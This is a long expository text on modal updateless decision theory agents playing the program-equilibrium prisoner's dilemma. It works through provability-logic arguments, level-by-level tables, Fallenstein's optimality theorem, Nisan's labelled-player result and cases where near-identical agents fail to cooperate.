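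The extra level comes from the order of the checks. Readers discussing *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* found the general pattern for Slepnev's 2011 agent, whose chicken rule considers the actions one at a time. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the agent doesn't take the first action it considers. Ruling out such a proof for the second action requires the consistency of PA+1. The cooperate-first version considers D second, so this stronger condition is the one needed to rule out a proof that it won't defect.

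Slepnev wrote that his 2011 proof for Newcomb's problem transfers easily to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. His agent does play against its copy exactly as modal UDT does. The results match the defect-first table if its chicken rule checks D first, and the cooperate-first table if it checks C first.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as this match. Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* represents the prediction as a sentence P, "the agent will take one box", and makes P equivalent to A, "the agent takes one box". Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and the prediction corresponds to the copy's move. The agent would most like to take both boxes when the predictor has predicted one, just as a player would most like to defect against a cooperator. That outcome is impossible because the prediction always matches the action.

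Slepnev's agent considers taking one box before taking both, and its rules reduce to those of the cooperate-first version. It takes one box at level 0, both boxes at level 1, and one box at every level from 2 on. It therefore gets the million dollars, though proving this requires PA+2.

### Cooperation that is true but not provable in PA

PA proves that the two copies make the same move and that each gets either 2 or 1, but it can't prove which payoff they get. PA+1 proves that the defect-first and lower-bound versions cooperate, since they do so at every level from 1 on. Proving that the cooperate-first version cooperates requires PA+2, because that version defects at level 1.

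FairBot also cooperates with its copy. It does so exactly when PA proves that it does, so the statement that FairBot cooperates is Henkin's sentence, "this sentence is provable". For the defect-first version, the corresponding statement is Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is not provable". Both sentences are true, but PA proves only Henkin's.

| Program playing its copy | X holds exactly when | Cooperates at | First system that proves it |
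|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | PA proves X | every level | PA |
| Defect-first and lower-bound | PA does not prove X | level 1 on | PA+1 |
| Cooperate-first | PA proves "not X" or does not prove X | level 2 on | PA+2 |

FairBot cooperates with its copy only if it can prove that the copy will cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that it can. Modal UDT doesn't need Löb's theorem here because it acts on a proof of "X implies X", which describes how the two moves are related and would be true even if both players defected.

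Giving the agent a stronger proof system doesn't make its cooperation provable in that system. Suppose the defect-first version looks for proofs in PA+n instead of PA. At a given level, X counts as provable in PA+n if it holds at every lower level from n on. Levels 0 to n have no such lower levels, so X counts as provable there and the agent defects. It starts to cooperate at level n+1, so PA+n can't prove that it cooperates but PA+(n+1) can.

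None of this lowers the agent's payoff against its copy, because the copy doesn't require a proof that the agent will cooperate, but it does matter against opponents that require one.

### Problems where only the action matters

The result against a copy is a special case of Benja Fallenstein's 2014 theorem that modal UDT can do as well as any agent on a certain class of problems, if it searches for proofs in a strong enough system.

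The theorem covers *provably extensional* problems, where PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Decision theorists often call such problems "fair", because they reward or punish an agent only for what it does and not for how it decided. Formally, a problem P has a slot for an agent's action. For a problem with two actions, write a and b for "this agent takes the first action" as applied to two different agents. The problem is provably extensional if PA proves

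> (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Provable extensionality is stronger than a similar property that every problem of this kind has. If PA proves that two agents take the same action, then we can substitute one for the other anywhere, even inside a □, and PA proves that they get the same outcome. A provably extensional problem must also give two agents the same outcome when they take the same action but PA can't prove that they do.

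For example, suppose a universe pays 2 if PA proves that the agent cooperates, and otherwise pays 1. A program that always cooperates gets 2. A program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent also cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, so this program gets 1. The two programs take the same action and get different payoffs, so the problem is not extensional.

A problem is provably extensional whenever the agent's action appears in the description of the universe only outside any □. In terms of programs, the universe may run the agent and use its answer, but it may not base the outcome on what PA can prove about the agent. The theorem doesn't cover problems in which the universe predicts the agent by proof, and modal UDT can do badly on them.

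The game against a copy passes this test. The universe runs whatever program is in the slot, uses its output as both players' moves, and gives a payoff of 2 for C and 1 for D. Modal UDT's code contains many proof searches, but they are part of the agent, not the universe.

In this setup, we compare modal UDT with other programs that each play against a copy of themselves, not against modal UDT. DefectBot, for instance, would play DefectBot and get 1. Modal UDT gets 2, which is the most any program can get.

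### Fallenstein's optimality theorem

In a provably extensional problem, each action has one outcome, whichever agent takes it, so we could write the outcomes in a table, such as "C leads to 2, D leads to 1". The table may be hard to work out, since an outcome might depend on a difficult fact of arithmetic. By Fallenstein's theorem, for every such problem there is a true statement we can add to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the enlarged system, gets the best outcome in the table.

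The proof simply adds the table itself:

1. The enlarged system proves which action leads to the best outcome, because the table is now an axiom.
2. The agent searches from the best outcome to the worst, so it will find this proof unless it stops earlier.
3. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good, and it takes that action.
4. The enlarged system proves only true statements, so the agent really does get the outcome in the proof.

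Spurious counterfactuals do no harm here, because the agent takes the action named in the proof it stops at and so gets the outcome named in that proof.

When the agent plays against a copy of itself, the table follows from the universe's code. PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2", so the agent needs no extra axiom.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version that a reader of the original theorem suggested. In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision procedure that we can describe in provability logic, provided its proof system can prove which action the rival would take and what outcome the rival would get. The system no longer needs the whole table, only the row for the rival's action. Since the problem is provably extensional, modal UDT can prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action. It then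 either takes that action or has already found one at least as good.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, who coauthored the paper by Barasz and colleagues, found a further simplification that removes the need for a special axiom for each problem. The level-by-level method shows why it works. If a statement is settled as true or false by level n, PA+n proves the statement or its negation. A problem has only finitely many actions and outcomes, so for some n, PA+n can prove the whole table. The agent therefore needs only a strong enough consistency assumption. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for a version of the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

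How large n must be depends on the problem, and no single n is enough for all problems. For example, suppose a universe determines which move the cooperate-first version, using PA, would make in this same problem. It then gives a payoff of 1 to any agent that makes that move and 2 to any agent that makes the other. Decision theorists call this an "evil" problem. It is provably extensional because, once the move to avoid is fixed, the payoff depends only on the agent's move.

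When the cooperate-first version itself faces this problem, it can never get 2. Its rules reduce to those for playing a copy, where the highest payoff is also impossible. It cooperates if PA proves "not X", defects if PA proves X but not "not X", and cooperates if PA proves neither. It therefore cooperates and gets 1, while DefectBot would get 2. PA can't prove that the cooperate-first version cooperates here, but PA+2 can, so a version of modal UDT that uses PA+2 proves that defecting yields 2 and defects. But this stronger version has an evil problem of its own that requires a still stronger system to solve.

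Getting 1 here isn't clearly a mistake. If the cooperate-first version had defected instead, the universe would have predicted that too and still given it 1. Other programs do better on this problem, but the cooperate-first version could not have got more by choosing a different move. In the match against a copy, modal UDT does well by both standards. No other program would get more in its place, and it would get less if it defected.

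### Unequal payoffs

In the discussion of his 2011 post, Slepnev called the prisoner's dilemma with identical algorithms and identical payoffs "trivial" for agents with an oracle. He thought the case with different algorithms would be moderately difficult. He believed the earlier solutions that he and others had found without oracles worked only because they favoured one outcome from the start. His example was cooperation based on Löb's theorem, as between two FairBots. On unequal payoffs, he wrote that "we have no foothold at all".

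One difficulty with unequal payoffs is that the players may disagree about which outcome to aim for. In the symmetric game, two copies can only both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. But if one player's favourite way of cooperating is the other's second choice, knowing that they reason alike doesn't determine who should give way. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that natural extensions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems.

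Some differences between the players' payoffs don't affect modal UDT's checks, because it uses only the ranking of the outcomes. If we multiplied one player's payoffs by ten, that player would still rank the four outcomes in the same order and look for the same proofs. But if each program's code contains its own payoffs, the two programs are no longer exact copies. X and Y are then different sentences, and "X implies Y" is no longer a tautology, so the agent must find another proof of that implication before it will cooperate on the basis of it.

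## What must be provable when the opponent is written differently?

All three versions of modal UDT also cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from their own whenever PA proves that the two make the same move in their match. Two programs can meet this condition even if they share no text and play differently against everyone else.

It helps to separate four relations between two programs:

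- They have *identical text* if they match character for character.
- They are *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it.
- They have *provably equal actions* if PA proves that X holds exactly when Y does, where X is still "the agent cooperates" and Y is "its opponent cooperates".
- Their actions *happen to be equal* if both cooperate or both defect, whether or not PA can prove it.

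When modal UDT plays DefectBot, both defect, but PA doesn't prove that their actions are equal. This is because every version of modal UDT cooperates at some level before defecting, and DefectBot never cooperates.

### Why provably equal actions are enough

Barasz and colleagues rely on a standard lemma of provability logic. If PA proves P ↔ Q, we can replace P with Q anywhere in a formula, and PA proves that the new formula is equivalent to the old one. This holds even inside a □, because PA also proves □(P ↔ Q). Anyone with a proof of P can then extend it to a proof of Q, and the reverse, so PA proves □P ↔ □Q. The same step works for a □ inside another □.

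It isn't enough for P and Q both to be true, because □P and □Q can still differ in truth value. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "PA is consistent" are both true, but PA proves only the first.

Suppose PA proves X ↔ Y. Replacing Y with X throughout the agent's rules gives exactly the checks it makes against a copy of itself. The agent therefore makes the same moves as it does against a copy and settles on cooperation. The opponent's move is the same at every level, so both players get 2.

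This argument doesn't depend on how the opponent works. For example, a program could run its opponent on the current match and return the same move. This copier is written very differently from modal UDT, and it would cooperate with CooperateBot, which modal UDT exploits. But PA can prove from the copier's code that Y ↔ X, so all three versions cooperate with it.

### Equal actions that PA can't prove equal

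A small change to the copier shows why the equality has to be provable. Suppose the copier first uses the halting oracle to check whether PA proves a contradiction, then copies the agent's move if PA is consistent and makes the opposite move if it isn't. PA is consistent, so this conditional copier always makes the same move as the agent. PA+1 proves this, but PA doesn't, because the two moves differ at level 0.

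Applying the level-by-level method to the cooperate-first version gives this table:

| Level | □(not X) | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | Cooperate-first | Conditional copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | D | D |

Both players settle on defection and get 1. CooperateBot would get 2 against the same opponent, because the copier would copy its cooperation. The table is the same as the one for the cooperate-first version against DefectBot. The copier defects at every level, so PA proves that it defects, and the agent cannot distinguish it from a program that would defect regardless.

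The defect-first version does better. At level 0 it defects and the copier cooperates. At level 1 the agent defects again, because "X or Y" held at level 0, and the copier now copies it. From level 2 on, both cooperate. PA still can't prove that the actions are equal, but it proves "X implies Y", since the actions differ only at level 0, where the agent defects and the copier cooperates. The lower-bound version makes the same moves. Provably equal actions are therefore sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

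*A model of UDT without proof limits* gives a reason to design an agent that responds to what PA can prove about its opponent rather than to what the opponent really does. The argument concerns programs that describe the whole world. Two such programs are logically equivalent if they return the same value, but they can still be different decision problems, and an agent shouldn't have to treat them alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, CooperateBot and an exact copy both cooperate with modal UDT, so Y is true in both matches. Modal UDT should defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with its copy. It can do so because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates but doesn't prove that the copy does.

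### Two programs with the same rules

In the most ordinary case, the opponent is the defect-first agent translated into another programming language, with renamed variables and added comments. "X implies Y" is then no longer a tautology, but PA can still prove from the code that both programs follow the same five rules.

That is enough to make their actions provably equal. At level 0 every □ statement is true, so the rules give both programs the same move. If they make the same move at every level below n, then exchanging X and Y makes no difference at those levels. Each check therefore gives both programs the same answer, and they make the same move at level n.

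In provability logic this is an instance of the uniqueness of fixed points, which the match against an exact copy used for a single sentence. Let p and q be two sentences that satisfy the same definition, in which the sentence being defined appears only inside a □. If PA proves p ↔ q, then by substitution the two definitions agree, so p ↔ q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves

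> □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q).

By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p ↔ q.

The same holds for a pair of sentences that refer to each other, such as the two moves in a match. The pair of moves (X, Y) satisfies the definition given by the agents' rules. Both players follow the same rules, so (Y, X) satisfies it too. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, so PA proves X ↔ Y.

Each program searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and such a proof exists. Neither has to check whether the other's code matches its own. Barasz and colleagues took the same view of FairBot's match with itself. They called it "a tidy logical accident" that the two players were identical, and wrote their main proof as if the players were separate programs. They also proved that any two modal agents' moves against each other depend only on the formulas that define them, not on other details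 of their source code.

Modal UDT doesn't need Löb's theorem against an exact copy, but when the opponent is written differently, the proof that the two moves are equal relies on it. PA still can't prove that either player cooperates.

### Responding only to behaviour

A program's designer chooses its formula, and a very different design could produce the same behaviour. Barasz and colleagues proved that this difference doesn't affect a modal agent's move either. If two programs are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves that a modal agent makes the same move against both.

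The proof again uses substitution. A modal agent's formula mentions only its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler programs. If we replace the opponent with a behaviourally equivalent one, PA proves that each of those moves stays the same, so the agent's own move does too.

Modal UDT doesn't quite fit this description, because its checks also mention its own move X. Barasz and colleagues showed that this makes no practical difference. X appears in its own definition only inside a □, so a fixed-point theorem lets us solve for X and get an equivalent formula that mentions only Y.

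JustBot, for example, is designed differently from FairBot but is behaviourally equivalent to it. It contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, regardless of how the opponent treats JustBot. FairBot's move always depends on the same statement, so modal UDT has to treat the two bots alike.

The theorem also covers an opponent B that is behaviourally equivalent to the modal UDT agent A. The theorem implies that A makes the same move against B as against itself. Since B is equivalent to A, B makes the same move against A as A does against itself. PA therefore proves that A and B make the same move against each other, so both cooperate.

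This reasoning fails for CliqueBot, which responds to text. There are two ways to reword CliqueBot, and it does badly with both.

If the reworded program cooperates only with its own new text, as Howard's did when he added spaces, it and CliqueBot both defect. PA can prove that their actions are equal by comparing the texts. That proof would have been enough for modal UDT to cooperate, but CliqueBot still gets 1. The two programs aren't behaviourally equivalent, because each cooperates with a text that the other defects against.

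Alternatively, the reworded program can store a quotation of CliqueBot's original text and cooperate only with a program that matches it. PA proves that this program is behaviourally equivalent to CliqueBot, meaning that the two act alike against every opponent. But when they meet, the new program cooperates because CliqueBot's text matches the quotation, while CliqueBot defects because the new program's text differs from its own. They get 0 and 3 respectively. Since CliqueBot treats this program differently from itself, by the theorem it is not a modal agent.

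Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that making CliqueBot cooperate with more programs doesn't remove this problem. His program cooperates with its "kin", programs that share an ancestor with it. A family might be, for example, one program and every program we can produce by systematically adding redundant instructions to it. A fixed procedure can check in finite time whether two programs are kin, and all members of a family cooperate with each other.

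But a family can't include every program that behaves like its members. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Kinship is decidable, so some program outside the family must behave exactly like those inside it. This outsider cooperates with every member, as the members do with each other, but they all defect against it. It also defects against a copy of itself, because a member would defect against it. Nakayama calls such a program altruistic, though the members defect against it only because they don't identify it as kin.

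Modal UDT checks only whether certain statements about one match have proofs, which its oracle can determine. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because it doesn't require deciding which programs behave alike. Because modal UDT relies on proofs, it can miss an equality that is true but has no proof in PA, as the cooperate-first version does with the conditional copier.

### Two versions that disagree about FairBot

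Two agents can provably take the same action when they play each other without being behaviourally equivalent. This is true of the defect-first and lower-bound versions, since the defect-first version cooperates with FairBot and the lower-bound version defects. They differ because a rule lets the defect-first version cooperate when it finds a proof that cooperating yields 0.

Suppose these two versions play each other, and let X be the defect-first version's move and Y the lower-bound version's move. Both check □(X or Y) first. The defect-first version then checks □(X implies Y), while the lower-bound version checks □(Y implies X), because its opponent's move is X.

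| Level | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | Defect-first | Lower-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | D | D |
| 1 | false | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | true | true | C | C |
| 3 | false | true | true | C | C |

Both players defect at level 0, so "X or Y" is unprovable at every later level, while both implications still hold. From level 1 on, both players cooperate. Their moves agree at every level, so PA proves that the moves are equal, and PA+1 proves that both players cooperate.

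A similar use of Löb's theorem works here, although the uniqueness argument doesn't apply directly because the two programs have different rules. Suppose PA proves X ↔ Y. Then both implications are provable, so each program cooperates exactly when PA doesn't prove "X or Y", and they make the same move. PA therefore proves that if X ↔ Y is provable then it is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves X ↔ Y. Both programs stop before reaching the rules on which they differ.

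### Nisan's theorem for labelled players

The argument for exact copies assumed that the game doesn't label one player as the row player. With labels, even two players with identical code receive different inputs, so X and Y are different sentences. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, proved that a close relative of modal UDT still cooperates when the players are labelled. The post works through the ideas behind Slepnev's oracle agent with the proofs written out, using formulas of arithmetic instead of programs.

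Both players use the same formula, which takes a description of the world and a number, 0 or 1, identifying the player whose payoff it should maximise. The payoffs are 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. These are the payoffs used so far with 1 subtracted from each, so the ranking is the same. Each player follows four rules:

1. If PA proves that it cooperates, it defects.
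2. Otherwise, if PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise, if there are payoffs a > b for which PA proves that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

Rules 1 and 2 are the chicken rule. Unlike modal UDT's checks, rule 3 requires the player to know the payoffs of both actions before it can compare them.

Nisan proves that both players cooperate if PA+1 is consistent. The main step is to show, in three cases, that PA proves the players make the same move.

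- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so both players defect by rule 1.
- If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, then PA proves its own inconsistency. By the previous case, it proves that both players defect, so both cooperate by rule 2.
- If PA+1 is consistent, neither player uses the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that they make the same move. Then it proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both cooperate by rule 3.

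In every case, if PA proves that the players make the same move, they do. We can formalize this argument in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they make the same move. The supposition in the third case is then true, and both players cooperate.

Slepnev commented that the result shouldn't need Löb's theorem. He suspected that Nisan had treated C and D asymmetrically in the agent's definition. Nisan later found a proof that doesn't use Löb's theorem, without changing the definition. The new proof changes only the third case.

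Suppose player 0 cooperates. It must have done so by rule 3, so PA proves that cooperating yields some a and defecting yields some smaller b. In this game cooperating can yield only 1 or −1, and defecting only 2 or 0, so a > b requires a = 1 and b = 0. (If PA proved an impossible payoff for an action, it would also prove that the player doesn't take that action, which can't happen if PA+1 is consistent.) Cooperating yields 1 only if player 1 cooperates, and defecting yields 0 only if player 1 defects. PA has therefore proved that the players make the same move, which gives player 1 the proof it needs to cooperate by rule 3 as well.

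The same argument works with the players swapped, so neither can cooperate while the other defects. PA can prove this without first assuming that it proves the moves equal, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

Both players defect at level 0 and cooperate from level 1 on, so cooperation requires only that PA be consistent. The stronger assumption about PA+1 ensures that they cooperate because they have proved that it benefits them, rather than because of the chicken rule, which makes them cooperate at level 1.

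The rules are not designed to favour either action, but they treat the two differently because a player needs a proof to choose C and chooses D by default. Nisan therefore also considered the game with the roles of C and D exchanged, so that both players do best if both choose D. It was at first only a conjecture that they would do so. The later method showed that they do if PA+1 is consistent, an assumption that is necessary here. The players choose D at level 0, C at level 1 because of the chicken rule, and D from level 2 on.

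### No need to search for copies

Modal UDT never has to work out which parts of the world are copies of itself, as Demski pointed out in a comment on cousin_it's post about the modal version. It needs only the logical consequences of supposing that it takes each action. If another program is provably equivalent to the agent, those consequences include the other program's move, so the agent treats that program as a copy "with no fuss".

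Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had discussed the same issue three years earlier. In that model, the world's source code doesn't mark where the agent's own code occurs. If someone scrambles the world's code in a way that PA can prove leaves the payoff unchanged, any proof about the payoff in the original world extends to the scrambled one, so the agent does equally well in both.

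A more obvious way to evaluate an action is to replace the agent in the world's code with that action and calculate the payoff. This requires finding every instance of the agent first, and one commenter remarked that anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that overlooked a reworded copy of itself would hold the copy's move fixed while changing its own. It would then defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed move, as in the dominance argument.

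## When do nearly identical agents fail to cooperate?

Two modal UDT agents can fail to cooperate when they differ only in which action they check first, or only in the strength of their proof system. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. In one pairing, the difference in checking order lets one agent exploit the other.

### Karl's objection

The chicken rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes an agent take any action that PA proves it won't take. The agent checks the actions one at a time, but the post doesn't specify the order. One commenter thought that the order "doesn't matter", because the agent would use the rule only if its proof system had proved something false. But Slepnev wrote in a comment on Nisan's post that swapping C and D in his agent shouldn't affect anything "except the chicken stage".

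In March 2013 a reader called Karl showed that this exception matters when two such agents meet. Agent A first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't defect, and agent B first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't cooperate. Each cooperates with its own copy. To find out what they do against each other, Karl looked at *models* of PA, structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Other models contain extra "numbers", and in some of them one of these extras counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, which makes the sentence "PA is inconsistent" true there. PA proves only what is true in all of its models. Level 0 in the level-by-level method represents the models in which PA is inconsistent.

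In such a model PA proves everything, so both agents use the chicken rule. A defects and B cooperates, which gives A a payoff of 3 and B a payoff of 0. PA therefore can't prove that their actions are equal. Karl used this to work out what the agents really do:

1. The only payoff PA could prove for A's defection is 3, and the only one it could prove for B's cooperation is 0.
2. A gives up unless it finds a provable payoff for each action. If it does, it defects, because 3 is the highest payoff there is, and B must then really cooperate.
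3. But B would cooperate only if it had proved that defecting yields less than 0, which is impossible.
4. So A gives up without choosing a move.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed his result only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself when it can't prove that it won't be the one to lose out. He thought UDT was a theory for a single player who looks for perfect correlates of itself in the world, and that games with several players probably needed a new idea.

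Another suggestion in the discussion was to drop the chicken rule. The agent would search all theorems of the form "if I take this action, I get at least u" and take the action with the highest u, or report an error if there was no highest. Karl showed that this agent always reports an error. Suppose PA proves that it does. Then PA proves that the agent takes no action, so it vacuously proves that each action yields at least u, for every u. There is then no highest u, so the agent reports an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent reports an error, and therefore the agent does. The lower-bound version of modal UDT avoids this problem because it starts from the highest payoff in the game and always has a default action.

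A third design would search PA's theorems in order until it found one stating that the agent doesn't take some action, and then take that action. Two such agents might use different orders. Karl answered that they would be safe if PA could prove that they both stop at theorems about the same action, but that otherwise the original problem returns. He thought every design would face some form of this problem, because PA always has models in which everything is provable, and an agent's behaviour in those models limits what PA can prove about the agent.

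### Defect-first against cooperate-first

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule and never gives up, so its matches end differently from those of Slepnev's agent. The results below again come from applying the level-by-level method to the agents' rules. Let X be the defect-first version's move and Y the cooperate-first version's move.

| Level | □(not Y) | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | □(X implies not Y) | Defect-first | Cooperate-first |
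|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | false | true | true | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | true | false | true | C | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | false | true | C | C |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | false | D | C |
| 5 | false | false | false | false | false | D | C |

At level 0 each agent takes the first action on its list. This makes "X or Y" count as provable at level 1, so both defect. At level 2 the defect-first agent cooperates because "X implies Y" has held so far. The cooperate-first agent defects because it would need "Y implies X" to cooperate, and that failed at level 0. At level 3 the defect-first agent cooperates because of its mistaken rule about a payoff of 0, and the cooperate-first agent cooperates by default because it has no checks left. From level 4 on, both agents use their defaults, so the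 defect-first agent gets 3 and the cooperate-first agent gets 0. PA+4 proves this outcome.

The first four levels contain each of the four possible pairs of moves once. Any statement that would rule out one of these pairs is false at one of these levels, so PA can't prove it. Neither agent therefore has any information about how the two moves are related. The defect-first agent exploits its opponent without having proved that it will.

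If we replace the defect-first agent with the lower-bound version, the result is the same, but the moves settle one level sooner. The cooperate-first agent loses because its default is C. If we make it search for lower bounds too, while still listing C first, it defects when it finds no proof. Against the usual lower-bound version, which lists D first, it no longer loses 0 to 3, but the two still don't cooperate. Their pairs of moves run DC, DD, CD and then DD forever. Listing the actions in different orders is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, and the defaults determine which agent loses as a result.

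### Different proof systems

Suppose both agents are defect-first, but one looks for proofs in PA and the other in PA+1, so the second agent ignores level 0 when it checks what is provable. Let X be the move of the agent using PA and Y the move of the agent using PA+1. The table lists the statement whose proof leads each agent to its move.

| Level | Agent using PA | Because it proves | Agent using PA+1 | Because it proves |
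|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | everything | D | everything |
| 1 | C | X implies Y | D | everything |
| 2 | D | Y implies X | D | X or Y |
| 3 | D | Y implies X | C | Y implies X |
| 4 | C | X implies not Y | C | Y implies not X |
| 5 on | D | nothing useful | D | nothing useful |

When they play each other, both agents end up defecting and get 1 each, though either would get 2 against its own copy. The first agent cooperates at level 1 while the second is still defecting. This makes "X implies Y" false at that level, so the first agent can never again cooperate on the basis of that implication. Two lower-bound agents with these proof systems also end up defecting.

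Two cooperate-first agents do cooperate in this situation. Their moves are CC, DC, DD, CD and then CC forever. By level 4 neither can prove anything useful, so both cooperate by default. This hardly counts in favour of the cooperate-first version, because the same default made it lose to the defect-first agent.

The agent with the stronger proof system gets no advantage here, though we might expect it to be able to predict the weaker one. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that such predictions can fail in general. The post considers *escalating* modal UDT, which uses a stronger proof system for each new search so that later searches can take into account that earlier ones failed. The conjecture was that a predictor with a still stronger system would predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would then choose the best action given a correct prediction. The post describes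 one universe where the predictor can't prove which action the agent takes, and another where the agent gets a payoff of 5, less than a program that always takes the other action would get.

### Why FairBots can use different systems

FairBots don't have this difficulty. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, for example if one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent.

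Two FairBots that use different proof systems will cooperate if the systems share a core to which Löb's theorem applies. Each system must prove everything the core proves, and the core must prove that they do. In the example, the core is PA. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second FairBots cooperate. If PA proves "A and B", then both systems prove it too, since each contains PA, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

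The level-by-level method gives the same result. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent checks only whether its opponent cooperated at level 0, while the one using PA+1 checks only the levels after 0. Both cooperate at level 0, where everything is provable. At each later level, each bot's opponent has cooperated at every level it checks, so both cooperate again.

A false axiom can lower an agent's payoff, though it doesn't in this match. For example, a program that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent will defect. But the FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can prove that the program cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

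FairBots tolerate such differences because they treat proofs only as reasons to cooperate. With added axioms, a FairBot can prove more statements about its opponent's cooperation, so it has more reasons to cooperate. Modal UDT also treats some proofs as reasons to defect. In the earlier match, the agent using PA+1 counts more statements as provable at level 1 than the agent using PA does. One of the extra statements is "X or Y", which makes the PA+1 agent defect while the PA agent cooperates.

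### What the lowest levels rule out

All of these failures begin at levels where some of the proof systems count as inconsistent. Those levels don't describe how either program really behaves, but anything PA proves must hold at all of them.

At level 0, where everything is provable, an agent makes the same move against every opponent. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggested more generally that if PA+m is inconsistent, a decision procedure can take at most m+1 different actions across all problems. When m is 0, this leaves a single action.

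The agents' fixed moves at level 0 are a serious obstacle to cooperation. Suppose two modal UDT agents use PA, and each cooperates because it has proved that its opponent will cooperate if it does. The two proofs establish converse implications, so PA proves that the agents' moves are equal. PA cannot prove this if the moves differ at level 0, even if they would agree at every later level. Such agents can both cooperate only through one of their other rules or by default.

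Giving both agents the same stronger system doesn't help. If the defect-first and cooperate-first agents both use PA+n, everything counts as provable at levels 0 to n, so the agents play DC at all of them. They then go through the same sequence as before, delayed by n levels, and end at DC again.

A program that would cooperate at a higher level can also behave exactly like DefectBot at low levels. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. WaitFairBot defects at levels 0 to K because PA+K counts as inconsistent there. At level K+1, it would start cooperating with an opponent that had cooperated at level K.

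Barasz and colleagues report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. For all three versions of modal UDT, K = 2 is enough. By level 2 they have settled on defecting against DefectBot, and WaitFairBot has so far made the same moves as DefectBot. They therefore defect at level K, and WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate. CooperateBot would get a payoff of 2 against WaitFairBot.

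### Twins that are only approximately alike

The 2022 essay *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* makes a broader argument about small differences. Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Exact twins run the same algorithm, so each reasons that its twin's move would change along with its own, and they cooperate.

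The essay objects that no real agent would run the ideal version of FDT or UDT. A real agent would have to approximate it by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb, and two agents would almost certainly do this differently, so they would be running different algorithms. When one agent imagines its own algorithm giving a different output, it has no reason to imagine the other's output changing too. It therefore holds the other player's move fixed and defects, by the dominance argument.

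The essay therefore recommends a version of UDT that uses conditional probabilities. Both agents approximate the same ideal theory, so the output of one is evidence about the output of the other. Each agent compares the probability that the other player cooperates given its own cooperation with the probability given its own defection. With the payoffs used here, cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half. The agents can differ somewhat and still meet this condition.

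The essay assumes that the two approximations are independent once we know what the ideal theory recommends. An agent that already knew the recommendation would therefore get no evidence about the other player from its own choice. The essay mentions this only in passing, but it seems important in the prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough that the recommendation may be easy to work out.

The essay answers several objections:

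- **The agents might happen to use the same approximation.** There are so many possible approximations that the essay considers the chance too small to matter.
- **They might converge on an obvious way to approximate the theory.** This would make their choices more strongly correlated, which also helps agents that use conditional probabilities. Agents that reason about their own algorithm's output would still need an exact match, which is unlikely if one has more computing power than the other.
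- **They might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems, including this one.** The essay replies that they would have to agree exactly on which problems count as easy, since it treats an algorithm as the whole table of its recommendations. If the tables differ in one entry, the algorithms are different.
- **An approximate agent might reason as if it were the ideal one, whose choice influences all the approximations.** The essay argues that two such agents would each expect the other to cooperate and would try to take advantage of it, so both would defect.

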